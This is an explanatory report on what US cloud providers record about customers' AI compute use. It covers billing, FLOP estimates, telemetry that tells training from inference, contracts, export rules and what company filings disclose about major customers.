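# Whether US Cloud Providers Track and Disclose Their Customers' Compute, and What Government Reporting Could Require

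## Rented AI computing power and who can know about it

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over a network. A cloud provider runs the computers in its data centres, and customers pay for what they use. AI developers mainly need large clusters of specialised chips, such as the H100 from the US company Nvidia, to train and run their models. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

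OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI developers, rent the vast majority of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips. As of early 2026, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. They rent largely because of cost. Frontier models need data centres with tens of thousands of chips, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites the upfront expense of building them and the savings that come with scale.

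Cloud providers have information about AI development that outsiders lack. No general US rule requires them to check who their customers are or to tell the government how much computing power each one uses.

### Machines, platforms and finished software

The usual vocabulary for cloud services comes from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards agency. It sorts services by how much the customer controls. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer gets processing power, storage and networks, and can run any software on them, including the operating system. Under platform as a service, the provider manages the servers and operating systems, and the customer supplies the applications. Under software as a service, the customer uses the provider's application, such as web email (the document's example) or, today, a chatbot in a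 browser.

A developer that wants to train a large model from scratch typically rents infrastructure. A business that sends questions to someone else's finished model is buying software and doesn't control the chips. Most oversight proposals therefore focus on infrastructure. Heim and colleagues also include platform services flexible enough to let customers use the hardware as they choose, but exclude services that offer access to a ready-made model.

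The kind of service also affects what the provider can see. A company that hosts a finished model handles every request itself. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 survey of ways to govern AI models in use, describes how Amazon's model-hosting service identifies each customer and supports audit logs, and how OpenAI by default keeps logs for 30 days to look for abuse. The survey treats such logs as something regulators could inspect. A company that rents out bare machines sees from the outside how many chips a customer uses, for how many hours, and how busy they are, so it may well know less about a training run on ten thousand chips than a chatbot company knows about one user's question.

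A cloud provider always knows, at least roughly, how much computing power a customer uses. Mell and Grance include metering in their definition of cloud computing, since providers usually bill customers by use.

### From the chip's owner to its end user

The terms "provider" and "customer" can cover a long chain of companies. The chips may belong to the cloud provider or to a joint venture with outside investors, an arrangement Epoch AI notes for some of the data centres of the AI company xAI. The building's operator may lease out floor space, power and cooling for servers that belong to others, which is called co-location. A cloud provider then rents out the machines. Its customer may be a reseller, which rents the capacity on to the end user, the organisation whose software runs on the chips. Each of these roles may belong to a different company, or one company may fill several. Amazon,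 for example, owns chips, rents many of them out, and has its own AI division that trains models.

Cloud companies ordinarily resell computing power. Microsoft, for example, gets some of the compute it rents to customers from neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI). The neocloud's customer is then Microsoft, regardless of who trains a model on the machines.

A provider can have an accurate name on the account and still not know the end user. Even if it knows the end user, it may not know the beneficial owner, whoever ultimately owns or controls that company. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, says customers can hide by using shell companies to conceal ownership, using virtual private networks to disguise location, and splitting one large job among several data centres so that no single rental looks big. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI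 Compute* (2026) identifies a limit in billing records that makes splitting effective, which is that each provider's records cover only its own customers and nobody combines them. The records also leave out machines that a developer keeps on its own premises.

### Units: FLOP, H100-equivalents and TPP

Three units recur in the debate, and they measure different things.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Researchers give the size of a training run as a total of FLOP, in the way one might give the length of a journey in kilometres. To get from a rental to a FLOP total, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) uses a formula with four inputs:

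$$\text{FLOP} = \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{active seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip actually reaches. Suppose a company rents 1,000 H100s for 60 days, which is 5.184 million seconds, and keeps them at 40% of their peak. Working with 8-bit numbers (each number takes up eight binary digits), an H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second. The total is then

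$$1.979\times10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 5.184\times10^{6} \times 1{,}000 \approx 4.1\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The bill shows the number of chips and the time, 1.44 million chip-hours in all, but not the utilisation or the numerical precision the customer worked in. With 16-bit numbers the H100 runs at half the speed, which would halve the FLOP estimate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes computing power as easy to measure, report and verify. That is right for chips and hours, but a FLOP figure worked out from a bill alone could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

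An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity, so the figure is the same whether the chips are running at full speed or idle. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplying the result by the number of chips. For chips that cannot work in 8-bit precision, it uses the 16-bit speed. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

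US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP, which is also a measure of capacity. It is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100 that gives 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the speed halves and the bit length doubles, so TPP stays the same and avoids the problem of speed varying with precision. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates a cap of 790 million TPP in an earlier export rule with roughly 50,000 H100s, which also works out to about 15,800 each.

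A November 2026 export rule on overseas data centres uses this unit and applies above a total of 12 million TPP, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, so the 1,000 chips in the example, at 15.8 million TPP, would exceed the threshold.

### Who, how much and what for

An outsider might want to know three facts about a rental: who is using the chips, how much they are using, and what they are using them for. The use could be training a model, running a finished one, or something unrelated to AI, such as a financial simulation. Each fact may have been recorded by the provider, reported to the government, or made public.

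Northgate, Tern and Larch are invented names for the parties in the earlier example of 1,000 H100s. Northgate, a US cloud provider, rents the chips to Tern, a reseller. Tern rents them to Larch, a start-up, which trains a language model.

Northgate's billing system records how much computing power was used, to the hour, and lists Tern as the customer. Larch's name is in Tern's books, which Northgate cannot see. Northgate has no record of what the computing power was used for, though its engineers could probably work it out. Heim and colleagues judge that providers can likely distinguish a large training run from other work using technical data they already have, without opening the customer's files. Providers could not tell from this what data the model learned from. Someone would also have to do the analysis, and Tan observes that providers generally say they do not monitor what customers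 run, partly to protect customers' privacy.

The government receives none of this information. Heim and colleagues distinguish keeping records from reporting them, and suggest that providers should in many cases hold the information and hand it over only when an existing legal power, such as a warrant, requires it. A warrant can help an investigator who already suspects Tern or Larch, but not an official who wants a list of everyone who rented 1,000 chips last quarter.

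The public gets even less, perhaps a revenue total in Northgate's accounts that includes Tern's payment. If Larch then releases its model with a technical paper that gives the number of chips and the length of the run, all three facts become public, even though no one has reported anything to the government and Northgate's own records still do not contain Larch's name.

Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2026, reports that this became known only because Reuters journalists searched through public Chinese procurement documents. Any records Amazon had of the arrangement were not public.

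Governments also have other sources of information. Tan points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk's attempt to estimate the total, expresses the hope that the government secretly keeps a credible figure of its own. The public does not know whether such a figure exists.

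### Why governments want the facts

Much of the pressure comes from export controls. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces these controls within the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls apply to goods that cross a border. BIS can require a licence to ship an H100 to Shanghai, but an engineer in Shanghai can use one in Virginia over the internet without anything being shipped. Tan explains that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export under BIS's authority, even if the buyer is a foreign company's subsidiary, so BIS has few tools for data centres on US soil. It has more power over data centres abroad because US chips must be exported to reach them, and BIS can attach conditions to the licence.

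Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*. Tan makes an exception for uses such as autonomous weapons, which need the hardware on site, but agrees that rented chips are more than enough to train a frontier model. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) roughly estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and knows of no provider that shares the figure with the public or the government.

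One argument for letting Chinese developers rent from US providers is that US intelligence might then be able to reach their work. Tan thinks this risk is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries. A strict reporting rule for US data centres alone could push more of them to rent elsewhere. Tan leaves open how much such intelligence is worth.

The other reason, which isn't specific to China, is that chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to trace. Sastry and colleagues point out that large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in one data centre and a great deal of power. A government that wants to know who is building the most powerful models can therefore start with the largest users of compute. Some have proposed that developers report their own training runs, but Heim and colleagues doubt that self-reporting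 will always be reliable. Cloud providers would be a second source. Banks already do a similar job for the authorities, and there are far fewer providers able to support frontier AI than there are banks.

A list of the biggest customers is useful only as long as dangerous models need a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues concede that some narrow models could be dangerous with little compute, and that better algorithms keep reducing the amount a given ability requires. The list would miss dangerous models that needed little compute for either reason.

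### The legal position in December 2026

US cloud providers have no general duty to verify their customers or to report their usage. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes what providers know about their large customers as "informal awareness". This seems fair, because a company about to rent out thousands of chips will want to know who is paying, but it decides for itself how thoroughly to check.

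Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, called for identity checks on the foreign customers of US infrastructure providers, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it as having imposed them. The checks depended on a Commerce Department rule that Heim and colleagues were still discussing as a proposal in 2024, and the rule never became binding.

Providers do have narrower obligations, such as reporting child sexual abuse material and answering warrants. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register lets some chips go to China if the recipient runs "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires overseas data centres that use advanced US chips to investigate who owns and controls their customers.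 Rogelberg confirms that it does not restrict foreign access to data centres in the United States. For example, a data centre in Malaysia must now find out whether a company renting its Nvidia chips has a Chinese parent, but the rule does not require this of a provider renting out the same chips in Virginia.

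## What a cloud provider's systems record about a customer

Cloud providers meter each customer's use for billing and monitor their own machines for faults. These measurements can reveal a good deal about what a customer is doing, but providers do not ordinarily look at the customer's code, training data or finished model.

Heim and colleagues sorted what a cloud provider's systems record about a customer into five categories: customer details, billing data, measurements of a whole cluster (a group of linked machines), measurements of each machine in it, and the customer's own code and data. They drew on six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and on the privacy policies of six companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave. Newer documents from the companies support their findings on customer details and billing, but there is less public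 evidence on technical measurements.

### Identity and payment

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, requires only a valid email address and a valid form of payment to open an account, according to its customer agreement (AWS, 2026). AWS's *Privacy Notice* (2025) lists much more information that AWS may collect, including names, street addresses, phone numbers, bank and card details, tax numbers, government-issued identification, and the location and internet address of the customer's device. But the list covers everyone whose information AWS might collect, including people who attend its events, so it doesn't establish that AWS checks a customer's identification before renting out a cluster.

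CoreWeave's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists fewer details for new accounts: name, company, address, email and phone number. Outside payment processors handle payment details, and CoreWeave does not store full financial account information. Under CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), customers must pay any invoice of $20,000 or more by bank transfer. Anyone who rents a large cluster on those terms therefore pays from a bank account, and the bank has presumably verified the account holder's identity.

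Heim and colleagues found the same broad kinds of record across their sample, which included Google and Microsoft, but they warn that customers could falsify much of this information. Even the largest contracts rely partly on the customer's word. In its *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave, OpenAI promises that it has identified itself accurately and is not on a US sanctions list. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta contains similar promises. Nobody needs to check who OpenAI is, but a provider that relies on the same promise from an unknown start-up is trusting the start-up to be honest.

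### Billing records

AWS bills monthly, but the cost and usage report it offers customers has a line for each hour of use, with the rate charged. AWS's *Line item details* explains the columns, which include the product, the operation (such as running a rented machine), the amount of use and, if the customer wants it, an identifier for the individual resource. AWS's *Column Definitions* describes another field for tracking costs or usage by account.

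Heim and colleagues consider billing data very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. That makes sense, since a customer who could reduce the recorded hours would get chip time for free, which gives the provider a strong reason to prevent it.

Customers can be billed for time when their chips are idle. Providers meter on-demand rentals in units that range from seconds to hours, while reservations run for days or months. A customer with a reservation normally pays whether or not the chips are busy, so the bill shows what the customer had access to. Heim and colleagues found no major provider that publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use.

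Billing and management records can also indicate what a customer is using its machines for. AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* excludes resource identifiers and metadata tags (labels customers attach to their machines) from the "customer content" that AWS promises not to look at without a reason. If a customer tags a cluster "pretraining", that promise does not cover the tag. AWS advises customers to keep confidential information out of tags.

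### From chip-hours to FLOP

Suppose a customer rents 16,384 H100s for 60 days. The bill shows about 23.6 million chip-hours. If every chip ran for the whole period at its 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations a second, the total would be

$$16{,}384 \times 5.184\times10^{6} \times 9.89\times10^{14} \approx 8.4\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Real training never reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips. At 40% utilisation, the total is about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

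| Input | Value in the example | Does the bill supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips | 16,384 H100s | Yes |
| Rented time | 60 days | Yes |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit | No |
| Peak speed | 989 trillion operations a second | No, but it follows from the chip type and the precision |
| Utilisation | 40% | No |
| Number of separate jobs | One | No |

The ceiling of 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations holds only if the customer uses 16-bit precision. In 8-bit precision, it doubles to about 1.7 × 10²⁶. Developers sometimes train this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites Inflection AI as having used 8-bit numbers for a large language model. For the same bill, the ceiling can therefore be below or above 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, depending on the precision used.

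Small differences in assumptions also change the result. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If each chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second, that would give nearly 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues apparently assumed a slower chip or left a margin.

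A bill is much more useful for ruling customers out. The 1,000 H100s that Northgate rented to Tern in the earlier example could have performed at most about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days, even at full speed in 8-bit precision. An official looking for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP could ignore that account without knowing anything else about it. Heim and colleagues expect that only a few customers of any one provider have access to enough chips for frontier training, so a simple search of the billing system should produce a short list.

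A provider needs measurements from its machines to estimate more accurately how much compute a customer used. Heim and colleagues call the measured figure an empirical compute budget and the bill-based figure a theoretical compute budget. The provider could multiply each chip's utilization by its peak speed, or estimate the number of operations from the flow of data in and out of the chip's memory. Power consumption gives a rougher estimate because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

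Even a perfect measurement of the cluster gives only an upper limit on the compute used in any single training run. The chip-hours would be the same whether the customer trained one large model, trained several small ones, or spent half the time answering users' questions with a finished model.

### Health and network measurements

Telemetry is data that machines automatically measure and send back. For a cluster, it includes power consumption and the traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues report that providers already collect both to keep the service running. For an individual machine, it includes how busy the chips are and how heavily they use their memory. Tools exist to collect this too, and some providers do.

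The most direct evidence comes from the six interviews, in which large and small providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect such data and use it to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. Published research supports this, since Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have all released studies of technical data from their own clusters. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites Patel and colleagues (2023), who studied power use across part of Microsoft's Azure cloud to plan its energy supply and found systematic differences between training and inference.

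Network data helps show which machines belong to the same job. Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so heavy traffic among a group of machines suggests they are working together, even if the provider can't tell what the work is. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. That traffic can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part in the job.

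### Telling training from inference

Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the model processes data and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) contributed to the errors, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The optimiser update then changes the parameters. Inference uses only the forward pass.

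The update is especially easy to spot. During it, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and does less arithmetic, so its power consumption briefly drops. A large cluster also shows broader signs. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of communication between them and little traffic to the internet. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists much the same signs. By contrast, a cluster that serves a chatbot exchanges messages with the outside world all day.

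Researchers used measurements from more than 3,000 jobs at an MIT computing centre to build programs that detect these signs. The programs recognised AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that such results would carry over to a commercial cloud, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of machine. A 5% error rate could also be too high if each false alarm went to a regulator.

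Rahman and Tajdari used a wider range of hardware, recording 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200 used in data centres. Once a second they took nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor was. The readings do not expose the customer's code or data, and collecting them does not noticeably slow the chip. In the basic test, where no one tried to disguise the work, their program correctly identified whether a run was training 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the rest as training. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty.

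The program was less accurate on chips it hadn't been trained on. When trained on one type of data-centre chip, it was more than 90% accurate on other data-centre chips, but when trained on a consumer chip, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%. When Rahman and Tajdari included training examples from the chip being tested, accuracy on new undisguised runs reached 100%. A cloud provider could therefore avoid most of this problem by collecting training examples on the chips it rents out.

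Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 from outside the chip, using a probe clamped around its power cables. They took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 openly available language models, each in training and in inference, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. Keeping only one reading in 256 made little difference to accuracy, so a deployed sensor could be far simpler.

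Nobody can falsify an external probe's readings by changing the software on the machine. An outside inspector would need physical access to the chips, which Gargiulo and Kulp expect would probably mean continuous monitoring on site. A cloud provider that runs its own data centre already has that access.

Both experiments were far smaller than the 16,384-chip example. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip and models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, while Rahman and Tajdari's largest set-up had eight data-centre chips. Large clusters might be easier to classify because they add network patterns that a single chip doesn't have, but neither team tested this. Both teams also tried disguising training as other work, and some disguises made detection less reliable.

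False alarms are a practical problem even with honest customers. At a 3% error rate, a provider that checked 10,000 jobs unrelated to training would wrongly flag about 300 of them. Rahman and Tajdari's program gives a probability, so a provider could require a higher one before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training runs.

Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider first identify the few hardware configurations suitable for frontier training, then ask the customers renting them to declare what they plan to do. Software would check the declarations against the telemetry, and staff would follow up on unclear cases. This seems much more workable than scanning every job in the cloud, because a customer spending tens of millions of dollars can reasonably expect questions from the provider.

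The readings also have to be trustworthy. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the underlying operating system or the hardware. That assumption fits a virtual machine, which runs on top of the provider's software, better than a "bare metal" rental like OpenAI's from CoreWeave, in which the customer gets the physical machine without that software. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, notes that current chips offer few readings an outsider can trust if someone has tampered with the machine. Saleh K. instead measured small delays in calculation and memory access, and found that they shift in recognisable ways when a chip is really in use.

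*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference could come to look alike as their designs converge. Developers already train models by having them generate large numbers of answers and then reinforcing the good ones, so part of the training run is inference. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, high numerical precision is not a reliable sign of training, since developers also train in low precision.

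*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed reliably classifying workloads from providers' data as an unsolved problem. The 2026 experiments make this look much more solvable for cooperative customers, but they do not show that any commercial provider does it.

### Confidential computing

Customers can encrypt data while it is stored or travelling over a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt it to work on it. Confidential computing also protects data while it is being processed. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that neither the rest of the machine nor the provider's administrators can read. Nvidia's H100 and data-centre processors from AMD and Intel have this feature, and Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that cloud providers were increasingly offering it.

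The provider still knows how many chips it has assigned to the account and for how long. It also supplies the electricity and carries the network traffic, so it can measure the volume and timing of both. Confidential computing therefore doesn't change the ceiling of 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider might lose some readings from inside the chip, but a probe on the power cable should still work because it doesn't depend on the software.

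Measuring power use has both benefits and risks for customers' privacy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals to recover a model's structure and even its parameters, and other research that reconstructed users' text from activity inside a model. A provider that recorded very detailed power data might collect some of the secrets that confidential computing is meant to protect. Rahman and Tajdari's once-a-second readings carry much less information, so they are preferable where they are accurate enough.

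Confidential computing could also help customers disclose selected facts. The protected area can produce a signed statement about what is running inside it, a process called attestation. A developer might use this to prove to its provider, or directly to a regulator, that it ran a particular safety test or did not use a particular data set, without handing over the model. Heim and colleagues thought this promising but unproven in commercial use. One method for verifying training data, by Choi and colleagues, still required the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier.

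### What providers say they monitor

AWS tells customers that it will access or use their content only as needed to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a government order. It makes no such promise about usage data. It automatically collects usage measurements, diagnostic reports, error records, logs, and the commands that customers' software sends to the service. Google Cloud's *Cloud Acquisitions Privacy Notice*, which applies to services from companies Google has bought, makes a similar distinction, covering "Service Data" but not "Customer Data".

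CoreWeave's right to access and disclose information depends on the contract. Its standard terms let it "access, read, preserve, and disclose any information" that it reasonably believes necessary for purposes such as answering a valid government request, investigating breaches of its terms or dealing with security problems. The two large customers whose contracts are public negotiated different terms.

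Meta's contract allows CoreWeave to monitor Meta's use of the service and to compile statistics from its logs. CoreWeave owns the statistics and may use them for internal business purposes, as long as they do not contain Meta's data or identify Meta. OpenAI's contract is much stricter, allowing CoreWeave to collect statistics only about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates, security events and "capacity utilization". Those statistics must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information.

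The capacity clause lets CoreWeave see how heavily OpenAI uses the machines. But the contract probably bars it from running a program like Rahman and Tajdari's to classify workloads, even if it has the technical ability. If the timing or nature of a training run counts as OpenAI's confidential information, which seems likely, CoreWeave may not compile statistics that would reveal it.

In this case CoreWeave hardly needs the telemetry to know the general purpose of the rental. Providers learn a lot about their largest customers by negotiating with them. When the two companies expanded their agreement in September 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced that the deal, worth up to $6.5 billion, would "power the training of its most advanced next-generation models". The company didn't specify which chips would train which model, or when.

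Under these promises, AWS and CoreWeave may still hand over customers' data when the law requires it. CoreWeave must normally warn OpenAI first and help it seek a court order to keep the information confidential. A provider could therefore comply with a mandatory reporting rule without breaching its existing contracts, but it would probably need OpenAI's consent to report OpenAI's usage voluntarily.

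A provider can't disclose a record that it never made or has since deleted, even if the law requires it. AWS keeps invoices for tax and accounting purposes, so a basic record of who paid and how much will probably survive for years. Neither AWS nor CoreWeave states in its privacy policy how long it keeps readings from individual chips. Two years after a training run, an investigator might find a record of the chip-hours but not of how busy the chips were.

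### Accounts, customers and owners

Cloud providers record usage by account rather than by company. AWS generally allows one account per email address, and a single company may have several accounts. If the company has grouped them under one organisation for billing, as AWS allows, adding up their usage should be straightforward. Otherwise, someone has to recognise that the accounts belong to the same company.

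A provider's total usage for a country depends on whether it counts customers by their own location or by their parent company's. AWS uses the customer's location to decide which AWS company the customer contracts with. Since June 2026, for example, all customers located in Mexico have contracted with AWS's Mexican company. AWS could easily total the usage of customers in Mexico, but that figure would include a Chinese group's Mexican subsidiary and leave out a Mexican group's subsidiary in Texas.

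To total compute by the owner's nationality, a provider would have to trace each account to a legal entity and each entity to its ultimate parent. The AWS and CoreWeave privacy policies do not expressly list a customer's ultimate owner, though AWS's broad heading of "corporate and financial information" could cover it. Sales staff surely know who owns their biggest customers, but it is not public whether any provider has used that knowledge to produce a total.

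Resale makes these totals less reliable. AWS forbids resale in its standard agreement. CoreWeave allows authorised resellers, and its terms then treat the reseller as the customer, as Northgate's records did with Tern. Google's privacy notice for acquired services defines "customers" more broadly, to include both its resellers and their customers, but that definition doesn't mean that Google knows who they all are.

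Heim and colleagues recommend standard reports that can be combined when a customer rents from several providers, and that include the customer's rate of compute use as well as the total. A high rate can show that a customer is capable of a very large training run even when its total at one provider looks modest. The provider could take each account's chip-hours from its billing system, but it would have to investigate who owns the account.

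## What company accounts and public databases reveal

Cloud providers' public accounts reveal some of what they know about their customers. Publicly traded US companies must tell investors when they depend heavily on one customer, and the largest AI contracts are often large enough to require this disclosure. Epoch AI combines company accounts with chip sales, analysts' reports and leaked figures to estimate who owns and who uses the world's AI chips.

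### The 10% rule

In 1979 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, recognised that relying on a few customers could get a company into trouble. It therefore required companies to disclose relationships with customers who contributed 10% or more of revenue, according to *Disclosure Of Major Customers In The Health Care Industry* (McEwen, 1990). The rule is now part of the accounting standard ASC 280. According to the exam-preparation site Fatskills, a company must disclose that such a customer exists, how much revenue came from it, and which segments of the business earned it. Companies under common control count as one customer, so a cloud provider must still disclose a large customer that spreads its spending across several subsidiaries.

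The standard doesn't require the company to name the customer. Until 2020, a separate rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, required a name if the customer was above 10% and losing it would seriously harm the business. The SEC then replaced that rule with a broader duty to describe any dependence on particular customers that matters to investors. Management now has wide discretion over whether to name customers, although SEC staff often ask companies whether their disclosures about major customers are adequate, according to the accounting firm EY (2023).

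Companies usually justify withholding a customer's name by saying that competitors would benefit from knowing it. Akamah's *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity* found that companies were also more likely to withhold names when their major customers could extract better terms from them and when their managers had low ability, which suggests that some managers are protecting themselves.

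### CoreWeave, Microsoft and Oracle

CoreWeave's accounts are unusually informative because a few customers provide most of its revenue. When it filed to list its shares in 2025, it named Microsoft as the source of 62% of its 2024 revenue but did not name another customer that provided 15% (Fortune, 2025). Its quarterly accounts now identify major customers only by letter. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the figures from the filing of 12 November 2026, and CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives those for the quarter to March.

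| Quarter ending | Revenue | Customers at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $1,365 million | 67% |
| March 2026 | $2,078 million | 45% and 20% |
| June 2026 | $2,575 million | 36%, 26% and 10% |
| September 2026 | $3,661 million | 30% and 24% |

CoreWeave warns that a label such as "Customer A" may refer to different customers in different periods. The Customer A that provided 67% of revenue in September 2025 may therefore not be the one that provided 24% a year later. In the latest quarter, the two largest customers together paid about $1.98 billion. The accounts give no individual figures for the customers who paid the other $1.68 billion.

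CoreWeave does name some customers elsewhere in the same filings, where it warns investors about risks. OpenAI's commitment of up to about $6.5 billion runs until May 2031, and Meta initially committed up to about $21 billion under a March 2026 order. But the filings identify customers only by letter when giving their shares of revenue, so an outsider can't reliably match those shares to the named customers' contract totals.

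At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $98.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, the accounting term for the value of services that customers have ordered but the company has not yet delivered. It expected to earn 36% of that within two years, 39% in the following two years, and the rest by the end of the seventh year. Its backlog, a similar measure, had reached about $132.5 billion by its third-quarter results, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). CoreWeave wrote in its *2025 Annual Report* that it expected to keep depending on a few top customers because its contracts with them are long-term.

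The 10% rule is much less useful for a company the size of Microsoft. In its annual report for the year to June 2025, Microsoft reported revenue of $281.7 billion and said no customer accounted for more than 10% of it. A customer could have spent $28 billion without being disclosed. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025, across all its providers, was reportedly $16.3 billion.

Microsoft has volunteered more about its future revenue. In January 2026, it told investors that its commercial customers had contracted for $625 billion of future services as of the end of December 2025, and that about 45% of this, roughly $280 billion, came from OpenAI. The disclosure did not include the number of chips involved.

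Oracle reported that it had $523 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of November 2025, and named Meta and Nvidia among the customers behind the latest increase. Earlier that year it had disclosed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year, starting in its 2028 fiscal year. It did not name the customer, which journalists later identified as OpenAI.

Nvidia disclosed in its accounts that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from companies that buy Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies the company as very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

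### From dollars to chips

CoreWeave's largest customer in the September 2026 quarter paid about $1.1 billion. The quarter had 2,208 hours, so at $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the payment would cover

$$\frac{\$1.098\times10^{9}}{\$2 \times 2{,}208} \approx 249{,}000\ \text{H100-equivalents}.$$

At $1.50 an hour the estimate is about 332,000, and at $3 it is about 166,000. All three prices are plausible. Epoch AI estimates that a one-year H100 rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and in the low $2s during 2024, and assumes that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50 per H100-equivalent in 2024. Big customers negotiate discounts, so the prices on providers' websites are a poor guide to what they pay. YipitData's *July 2026* (2026), a market update from a firm that analyses cloud bills, found that Azure customers were paying just under $1.50 per chip-hour, after a year of rising prices.

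That last figure is a price per chip, but chips differ in computing power. Nvidia's GB200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so a customer who pays twice as much per hour for a GB200 as for an H100 gets more computing power per dollar. CoreWeave does not break down each customer's payments by type of chip in its accounts.

Estimates based on contract totals also depend on when the money is spent. Spread evenly from March 2026 to December 2032, Meta's $21 billion contract with CoreWeave would come to about $3.1 billion a year, enough to rent 179,000 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each. If CoreWeave needs time to build the capacity and most of the money covers the last five years, it would pay for about 240,000 in those years.

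The price can also include things other than chips, or leave out part of the deal. Epoch AI notes that reported spending on compute may cover auxiliary costs. In March 2025, CoreWeave gave a "strategic customer" shares worth $350 million in connection with a commercial agreement, so that customer's real price is lower than its payments suggest. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. If that paid for Colossus 1 alone, the rate would be about $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent. The true rate must be lower, but it can't be calculated without knowing how much of Colossus 2 is included.

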